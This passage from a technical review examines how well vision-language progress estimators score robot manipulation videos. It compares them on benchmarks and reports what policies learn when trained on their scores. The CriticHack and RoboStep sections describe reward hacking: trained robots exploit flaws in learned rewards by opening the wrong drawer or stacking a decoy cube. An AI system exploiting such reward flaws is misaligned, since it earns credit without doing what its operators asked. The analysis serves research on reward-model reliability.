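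Among specialised models with one camera, VLAC-Cut had the best F1 score for detecting falls in task progress, at 0.272. With extra cameras, the 4-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine 2.0 reached 0.316. The general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score overall, at 0.366. Predicting a fall every time would score about 0.18. Of the falls GPT-6.1 Sol predicted, 74% were real, but the model missed three-quarters of the actual falls. Many specialised models also predicted falls while the task was advancing, and the median one did so on a quarter of those steps.

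If the reward is the change in score, a false dip doesn't change the robot's total undiscounted reward once the score recovers. A missed fall, however, lets the robot keep the reward for work it has undone.

Detection also depended on what caused the fall in progress. General-purpose models detected drops and failed releases far more often than their overall rate of predicting falls would suggest, but they barely exceeded that rate when a robot put an object in the wrong place. A model that doesn't check the instruction can recognize a drop as a setback but will mistake a wrong placement for progress.

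Robometer detected 26% of all falls but 55% of those in which the robot lost something it had achieved. The 55% figure is rough because it covers 66 falls in only seven attempts. It is consistent with examples from Robometer's developers, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, in which the score drops sharply after a spill or a dropped object. But *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) shows failed attempts in which Robometer's score stays high after the robot has gone wrong. Both sets of examples are hand-picked, and a model that detects some setbacks and misses others would produce both.

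Liang and colleagues also compared the scores with elapsed time on 131 attempts in which the task label either fell at some point or ended below completion. For 17 of the 27 estimators, the score correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the label on most of these attempts. Robometer's score did so on 75% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol's on 39%. The median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every estimator, so most estimators tracked elapsed time only slightly more closely than the label and did not simply reproduce it.

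The bias towards predicting progress is clearest when the camera shows nothing relevant. In 22 videos with no view of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models judged the later of two images to be closer to completion 55% to 99% of the time. The prompt forced them to choose "closer" or "further". When they could give percentages instead, their scores hardly changed. None of the 27 estimators could report that it lacked the evidence to judge.

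### Playing a video backwards

In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) test whether an estimator only tracks elapsed time by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. A good estimator's scores should rise and then fall. Their measure, Cycle-VOC, averages how well the scores follow the expected direction in each half. An estimator that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, so its average is zero.

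The 32-billion-parameter version of TOPReward had an ordinary VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of 0.25, so its scores must have mostly risen even while the video showed the work being undone. Robometer and RynnValue-4B, which had both trained on clips with altered frame order, had Cycle-VOCs of 0.89 and 0.82.

An estimator that passes the reversed-video test isn't tracking only elapsed time. But reversed videos don't show real setbacks, such as a cup that has rolled away or broken. Robometer does well on reversed videos but missed about three-quarters of the real falls in RRM-Bench-1K.

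General-purpose models have improved on this kind of test. In January 2026, *RoboBrain 2.5* reported correlations of 0.78 for GPT-5.2 on forward videos and 0.11 on reversed ones. GPT-6.1 Sol had a VOC of 0.99 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.96 in RoboValue. The two tests use different videos and inputs, though, and Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to keep credit for completed work and remove it when that work was undone.

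A model that responds to reversals may still fail to keep count. On successful videos in which similar scenes recur, Robometer's scores had almost no correlation with time (0.02), and RynnValue-4B's correlation was negative (−0.24). Zhang and colleagues, who built ProgressCompass, found a similar weakness with their button-pressing test. TOPReward's larger version scored 0.91 on the recurring scenes, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would also score high, because these videos contain no setbacks. Only GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder, a model trained to grade partial outcomes, did well on both reversals and recurring scenes.

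An estimator can also respond to activity instead of results. RoboValue includes attempts in which a robot tries to correct a mistake and fails. The larger TOPReward model's scores rose during 73% of these corrections, as they should if the robot is getting closer to fixing the problem. After the corrections had visibly failed, the scores fell in only 28% of cases.

*ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores depend on the right object. Each of 500 simulated videos was paired with its correct instruction and with one that named the other object on the table. Robometer had a VOC of 0.983 under the correct instruction. Under the wrong one, its score still rose for 76% of the video, although the robot never approached the named object. VOC does not measure this error, because it uses only the correct instruction. The ARS system lists the events in a video and checks each against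 the images before assigning scores. Its scores rose for only 8% of the video under the wrong instruction.

### No definition clearly leads

The table shows RRM-Bench-1K results for estimators that received one camera view at a time. Endpoint agreement measures how well an estimator's final scores rank attempts at the same task by completeness. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relationship.

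| Model | What it predicts | VOC | Falling F1 | Endpoint agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-4B | Seconds to completion | 0.459 | 0.235 | 0.419 |
| ProcVLM-2B | Progress, after listing the remaining actions | 0.382 | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| TOPReward-8B | Probability that the task is complete | 0.379 | 0.182 | 0.081 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0-4B | Change between a before and an after image | 0.598 | 0.242 | 0.311 |
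| Robometer-4B | Progress, success and preferences between attempts | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.473 |
| RoboReward-4B | Grade from 1 to 5 | 0.807 | 0.072 | 0.314 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | Average grade from 1 to 5 | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.572 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | Gains and losses of progress | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.261 |

The first four models each measure something different, and their falling F1 scores range from 0.182 to 0.242. Before-and-after comparison scores slightly higher than time to completion, but changing the prompt can make a larger difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, scored 0.240 when it gave percentages for shuffled frames, 0.305 when it gave them for frames in order, and 0.329 when it compared two images at a time.

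Models with the same kind of target can also differ widely. Like RynnValue, which predicts the seconds left, Robo-ValueRL predicts the number of steps left, but it scored only 0.175 even with several cameras. RoboReward and Flora-Rewarder both grade attempts from 1 to 5. RoboReward outputs a whole number, while Flora-Rewarder averages the grades, weighted by their probabilities, so its score can reflect small changes. Flora-Rewarder is also larger and was trained on different data.

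Training data may explain these scores more than the definition of progress does. VLAC-8B learned to predict signed changes in progress from the time between two frames, as Nie and colleagues describe, and had a falling F1 of 0.169. VLAC-Cut also predicts signed changes, but it trained on video that annotators had relabelled to include failures and recoveries, and it scored 0.272. VLAC-Cut has nearly four times as many parameters, which could have contributed to its higher score. However, larger models within the same series did little better than smaller ones.

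The number of cameras also makes the results harder to interpret. Robo-Dopamine takes three camera images as input, so in the single-camera test Liang and colleagues had to put the same image in all three slots. Adding the other cameras raised the smaller 2.0 model's falling F1 from 0.242 to 0.316. Flora-Rewarder, which received the extra views tiled into one image, did not improve.

The benchmark also favours one definition, because its label is essentially the fraction of subtasks completed. Even an exact estimate of another target could score badly. For example, an exact success probability stays flat while a reliable robot makes steady progress, and the test counts every unchanged score as a miss. About half the falls in the label come at the end of a failed attempt, when the labelling program removes credit it added during the attempt. An estimator that raised its score only after a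 grasp succeeded would miss these falls without being wrong about the task. None of the 14 specialised methods predicts discounted value or the chance that a particular policy will eventually succeed, so the results provide no evidence about those two definitions.

### Judging endings and judging steps

The estimators did much better at comparing whole attempts. For each of 28 tasks, Liang and colleagues picked the attempt to which an estimator gave the highest final score. This was the most complete attempt 85% of the time with GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% with Flora-Rewarder, but only 38% with TOPReward-8B, compared with 44% for a random choice. A clock cannot rank attempts this way because it gives them all the same final score.

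Final scores from some models also work well as a filter. When Liang and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth of all attempts, 100% of those kept using Robometer's scores were fully complete, as were 93% using RoboReward's and 90% using RynnValue-8B's, compared with 47% of a random selection. ProcVLM and VLAC-8B did no better than random.

A model's accuracy at judging endings does not carry over to judging steps. RoboReward was the worst specialised model at detecting falls but one of the best filters. VLAC-Cut was the best single-camera specialised model at detecting falls, but it gave half of the failed attempts in the first two test sets final scores typical of a success. This share was 9% for Robometer and 3% for Flora-Rewarder. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and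 that an accurate estimator may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

Filtering can tolerate more scoring errors because it uses only the order of the final scores. If an estimator misses a drop in progress halfway through but scores the ending correctly, the filter still works. A developer who keeps only the top tenth of attempts can also discard many good ones by mistake without much harm. Training on dense rewards also uses the intermediate scores, so a missed drop can encourage the action that caused it.

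When the scores are used as a filter, the attempts are also fixed before scoring. Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts, half of them successful, and the estimator gives high scores to all 50 successes and to 5 of the failures. Keeping the 55 high-scoring attempts yields a set that is 91% successful. If the same scores are used as a reward, the policy can learn to repeat whatever the robot did in those 5 failures. This happened in CriticHack, where the robot increasingly opened the wrong drawer.

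## What policies learn when trained on progress rewards

Testing an estimator on recordings cannot show what a policy will learn when it trains on the estimator's scores. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour in *No Free Checker* and found that robotics researchers had hardly measured what policies learn from such scores by the time the survey's search ended in July 2026.

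Two studies from late 2026 provide some of the missing evidence. RoboStep compares many rewards on the same tasks, and CriticHack records what robots do when a learned score rises.

### Seventy-five tasks and ten rewards

*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 75 simulated tasks. Fifty came from the Meta-World benchmark and 19 from ManiSkill, with tasks such as opening drawers and inserting pegs. The other six came from SoftGym, which simulates cloth, rope and water. For each task, the policies differed only in their reward. They all started untrained, had the same network and inputs, and practised for the same amount of time.

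RoboStep is a reward method that divides a task into ordered steps. Before training, a vision-language model writes a program that measures progress within each step, for example by the distance between the gripper and an object. The robot earns reward only for progress on the current step. When a "gate" confirms that the step is complete, the robot gets a one-time bonus and starts earning reward for the next step. The gate can be a rule that checks the simulator's state or a vision-language model that checks camera images. The policy also receives the current step number.

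The comparison included five models that score camera images. Robometer, RoboReward and TOPReward appeared in earlier sections. The other two are LRM-Progress, which predicts progress directly, and SOLE-R1, which reasons in words about recent frames before giving a percentage. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) designed SOLE-R1 to serve as a robot's only reward.

| Reward | What earns reward | Average success |
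|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | Success at the end | 8.8% |
| Subtask bonuses | Each completed subtask | 11.8% |
| SOLE-R1 | Predicted progress | 11.8% |
| RoboReward | Predicted grade from 1 to 5 | 8.1% |
| LRM-Progress | Predicted progress | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | Predicted probability that the task is complete | 4.5% |
| Robometer | Predicted progress | 4.4% |
| RoboStep, image gates | Progress within the current step, plus bonuses | 49.0% |
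| RoboStep, rule gates | Progress within the current step, plus bonuses | 58.8% |
| Benchmarks' own rewards | Hand-written measures of the task | 67.0% |

Four of the five visual scores did worse than the terminal reward. RoboStep's lead in the overall averages did not extend to the SoftGym tasks, which use their own performance measure instead of a success rate. On those tasks, the terminal reward averaged 37.2%, almost the same as RoboStep with image gates (38.3%) and more than RoboStep with rule gates (31.2%).

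### What the steps add

The large gap between RoboStep and the visual scores does not show that step-by-step rewards are better than a single progress score. RoboStep's within-step rewards used exact positions, grasps and water particles from the simulator, while the visual models had only images. The vision-language model could also revise a reward program, for up to five rounds, if the program led to less than 50% success during development.

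The image gates relied on the simulator too, because they checked an image only when the simulator's state suggested that the step might be complete. Zhang and colleagues also tried checking at fixed intervals, as a real robot would have to. On ten Meta-World tasks, the best interval gave 31.4% success, compared with 92.2% for rule gates. On five ManiSkill tasks, the figures were 43.7% and 62.0%.

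The table shows how much the within-step measurements matter. Without them, a bonus for each completed subtask gave only 11.8% success, the same as SOLE-R1.

A separate test on 18 tasks isolates the step structure better. All the rewards used the same simulator measurements, but the "all-dense" version rewarded every step's measure at the same time and gave no bonuses. The figures are averages over the three benchmarks, all with rule gates.

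| Reward | Policy receives the step number | Policy does not |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with bonuses | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps at once, no bonuses | 42.8% | 40.2% |

The step structure added 25 points when the policy was given the step number, but only about 7 when it was not. On Meta-World without the step number, rewarding everything at once did better (53.0% against 46.4%). A likely reason is that the same observation can earn different rewards in different steps, which makes learning harder for a policy without the step number.

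Rewarding one step at a time avoids conflicts between steps. In many of the Meta-World picking tasks, for example, the first step rewards an open gripper and the second rewards holding the object. If both count at once, the robot loses some reward by closing its gripper. The all-dense version removed both the one-step-at-a-time rewards and the bonuses, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

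The bonuses also increase towards the end of a task. For pushing an object with a stick, they are 16, 70, 230 and 320, so the last step provides about half the total. Stopping early is therefore less attractive than it would be with equal bonuses.

Gate errors can undo these benefits. Zhang and colleagues added errors to the gates on several Meta-World tasks. When the gate wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, success fell from 94.0% to 21.8%. Wrongly rejecting 30% of completed steps lowered it only to 66.0%. After a wrong rejection, the robot can try again, but after a wrong acceptance, it receives a bonus for unfinished work and starts learning the next step too early. Frequent checks create more opportunities for wrong acceptances. On Meta-World, checking every 16 steps gave 12.7% success, while checking every 128 gave 31.4%.

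The step number normally only increases, so it can become wrong after a setback. In another test, the researchers made trained robots drop an object or moved the target after a step was complete. With the uncorrected step number, the robots recovered in 3 of 200 attempts. When a vision-language model compared images from before and after the disturbance and corrected the number, they recovered in 152. The policies had not practised such recoveries, so they already had the necessary skills and had failed because they were attempting the wrong step.

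### Why the visual scores did badly

The poor results for the visual models also depend on how Zhang and colleagues turned scores into rewards. They used the raw score as the reward, and between predictions they either repeated the last score or interpolated. As an earlier section explained, a policy rewarded with the raw score can earn more by waiting than by finishing. Robometer's developers avoid this by penalizing every step and ending the attempt when it appears successful.

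However, the raw score cannot be the whole explanation, because Schroeder and colleagues also used SOLE-R1's predicted progress directly as reward, and their robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. These robots also started with random behaviour and had no other reward, but they used a different training method that reuses past experience, and they learned from camera images instead of the simulator's state. Zhang and colleagues found SOLE-R1 particularly sensitive to how often it made predictions and how they scaled its scores. The 11.8% is therefore a result for one combination of estimator, conversion and training method.

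The discount factor also matters. The ManiSkill policies were trained with γ = 0.8, which reduces a reward 20 steps away to about 1% of its value. At that rate, a terminal reward has little influence on early actions, and policies trained with one reached only 3.2% success on those tasks.

A low success rate can also have two different causes. Schroeder and colleagues compared the highest progress each model predicted with what the robot achieved. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro supplied the rewards, robots mostly failed by finding behaviour that scored highly without completing the task. With SOLE-R1, failed robots more often had low scores, which correctly reflected the failure but were too flat or noisy for the robots to learn from.

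### The wrong drawer

Even a rising success rate can hide learned misbehaviour. In the CriticHack experiment from the first section, training on Robometer's score made a robot more likely to open the requested middle drawer, but also more likely to open the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations. On the drawer task, they ran five training runs for Robometer, five for a control reward and three for each of the other rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run. They tested the resulting policies on the same 512 starting conditions. The simulator classified an attempt as a success if the middle drawer was at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-drawer failure if the attempt missed this goal and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

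In the main runs, the robot received a reward only once, at the end, equal to Robometer's predicted probability of success in the final frame. These runs therefore test a learned judgment of the outcome rather than a dense progress reward.

The control used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 mm. Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than this control (margin of error 3.8 points). RoboReward had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.6.

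The researchers also tested an exact dense reward, starting from a different policy. At each decision, the robot received the increase in the middle drawer's opening, which is the plain difference between successive values of an exact progress score. Success rose by 13.3 points, and wrong-drawer failures fell by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. With Robometer, success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8. Dense progress rewards therefore did not cause the wrong-drawer failures here, at least when they measured the correct drawer exactly.

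Robometer's error comes from how it uses the instruction. It distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but does not reliably distinguish one drawer from another. When the researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell to almost zero. With the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75 on average) than those that opened the top one (0.60).

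The problem also appeared when the researchers ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm without further training. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |

### Which outcomes become more common

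Training can encourage a policy to choose the wrong drawer even if Robometer does not score it higher than the right one. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of training, in which the policy receives reward minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

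When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, an attempt that opens the wrong drawer can replace any other attempt, so the average reward for opening the wrong drawer should be compared with the average for all attempts.

The original policy's 512 attempts consisted of 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures. Their average Robometer score was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. The calculation below gives every attempt its group's average score and uses β = 0.5, which gives changes of about the measured size.

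| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Multiplier, e^(2r) | Calculated share after | Measured share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 22.9% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.4% | 47.6% |

Successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both score far above the other failures, so both become more common as the other failures become rarer. If every success scored 1 and every failure 0, the wrong-drawer share would fall to 6.7% in the same calculation. The calculation is approximate because it changes only how often existing behaviour occurs, while real training can also create new behaviour.

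The competing attempts can differ from task to task. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a similar decoy cube stood nearby. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the correct cube. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes.

Robometer gave higher scores to cubes from the second position, whichever cube was there. Before training, Luo and colleagues correctly predicted whether decoy stacks would increase or decrease in each of three arrangements. With a near-red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes changed places, decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. The same fall occurred when training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one.

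Developers can use this rule before training by scoring a few hundred attempts from the original policy. The rule correctly predicted whether wrong-object behaviour would increase in all nine comparisons, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. Someone has to label the outcomes, and the check covers only the kinds of failure they thought to label.

As another safeguard, Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the trained policy with several models that were not used to train it. This catches errors that the models do not share. But RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, the same as successes, so including it among those models would not have revealed Robometer's mistake.

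### Adding progress and a cost per step

Robometer's published training recipe uses both its progress score and its success prediction. The reward at each step is the predicted progress minus 1, which is the "score minus a constant" conversion described earlier. The attempt ends when the model's predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6.

The stopping rule can favour wrong-drawer failures over successes. On a separate set of attempts by policies trained with a simpler method, it would have stopped 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It would have stopped the wrong-drawer failures earlier, after an average of 236 steps versus 295 for successes. If predicted progress averaged 0.5 in both cases, the total penalty would be 118 for a wrong-drawer failure and 147.5 for a success.

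Luo and colleagues also trained policies on the recipe, starting from the same demonstration-trained policy as in the main experiment. Success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1. Training on the final success score alone produced a larger gain in success and about the same increase in wrong-drawer failures.

The robot received the recipe's total as a single reward at the end of each attempt, and every attempt ran for its full length. The experiment therefore shows which attempts the recipe gives higher totals, but not how well a robot learns from the recipe's individual rewards.

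### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Luo and colleagues found a fix that does not require retraining Robometer. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction did not mention back in its original position, rendered the video again and scored the new version. If the robot opens the upper drawer under an instruction that does not mention it, the new video shows that drawer staying still.

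This lowered the average score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the repaired reward raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the policy trained on the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

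A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all of the original successes had nudged another drawer slightly, so the rule removed their reward too.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore objects, so it is difficult to use when training on a physical robot. It also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a vase while opening the correct drawer, the new video shows the vase standing, so the reward includes no penalty.

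### Training estimators on bad behaviour

The wrong-drawer case is one example of a wider problem. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot reward models give scores that are too high because their training data contains too little bad behaviour. Many datasets leave out failures, and collecting dangerous ones is costly.

ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine scored videos of real robots that people had also scored. For simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked pairs of attempts the same way people did 72–77% of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models gave high scores because the lid was still moving towards the table.

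Some of the disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues added up the scores over each video. A slow attempt could therefore receive a higher total than a quick one even if each score was correct. The lid example does not have this problem, since the scores kept rising during the collision.

To remedy this, they propose collecting and sharing recordings of failed, careless and unsafe behaviour. As a first test, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failure improved accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They did not retrain a reward model or use one to train a robot, so these results concern only the ranking of recordings.

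Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert videos, with some clips reversed. Robot policies trained with this version were much more likely to earn high scores without doing the task than policies trained with the full version, which had also learned from simulated attempts in which random actions disrupted a demonstration. The progress labels for these attempts were based on distances between the robot, the object and its goal. The result suggests that artificial failures can help, though random mistakes may not include the plausible ones that a policy finds during training.

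Tian and colleagues argue that it is hard to measure how often a reward model accepts bad behaviour when all the available examples are good. This is their reply to the objection that estimating the model's uncertainty would take less effort than collecting failures. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Wan and colleagues note that even a good collection of failures can become outdated, because training the policy further changes the behaviour that the reward model has to score.

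### Bad definitions and bad estimates

More data fixes an estimation error only if the definition of progress already gives the right answer. If progress is defined as success probability, an exact estimate would correctly give the wrong drawer no credit. Labelled examples of wrong drawers could therefore correct Robometer without changing what its score means.

Elapsed fraction does not define a score for an attempt that ends with the wrong drawer open, because no successful demonstration ends that way. Giving this failure a low score requires another rule, so adding bad behaviour to the training data also changes the definition of progress.

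Whether the reward penalizes hitting the bowl depends on what counts as success. If the success labels follow the full instruction, the exact probability of success drops to zero when the lid hits the bowl. If the reward instead uses a list of subtasks that contains only "lift the lid" and "put it on the table", it still gives full credit despite the collision, and a more accurate estimator would give that credit more reliably.

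Robometer's recipe has both kinds of fault. If it measured the middle drawer's opening and detected success exactly, a robot that opened only the wrong drawer would lose 1 at every step until time ran out, the worst possible result. But a robot that opened the correct drawer quickly would still earn more than one that opened it slowly, because the reward includes a penalty for each step.

A policy can fail to learn a task even when its reward is exact and suitably defined. RoboStep's terminal reward came from the benchmarks' own success checks, so there was no learned estimator to exploit. Policies trained on it still averaged only 8.8%, probably because a reward given only at the end provides so little guidance.
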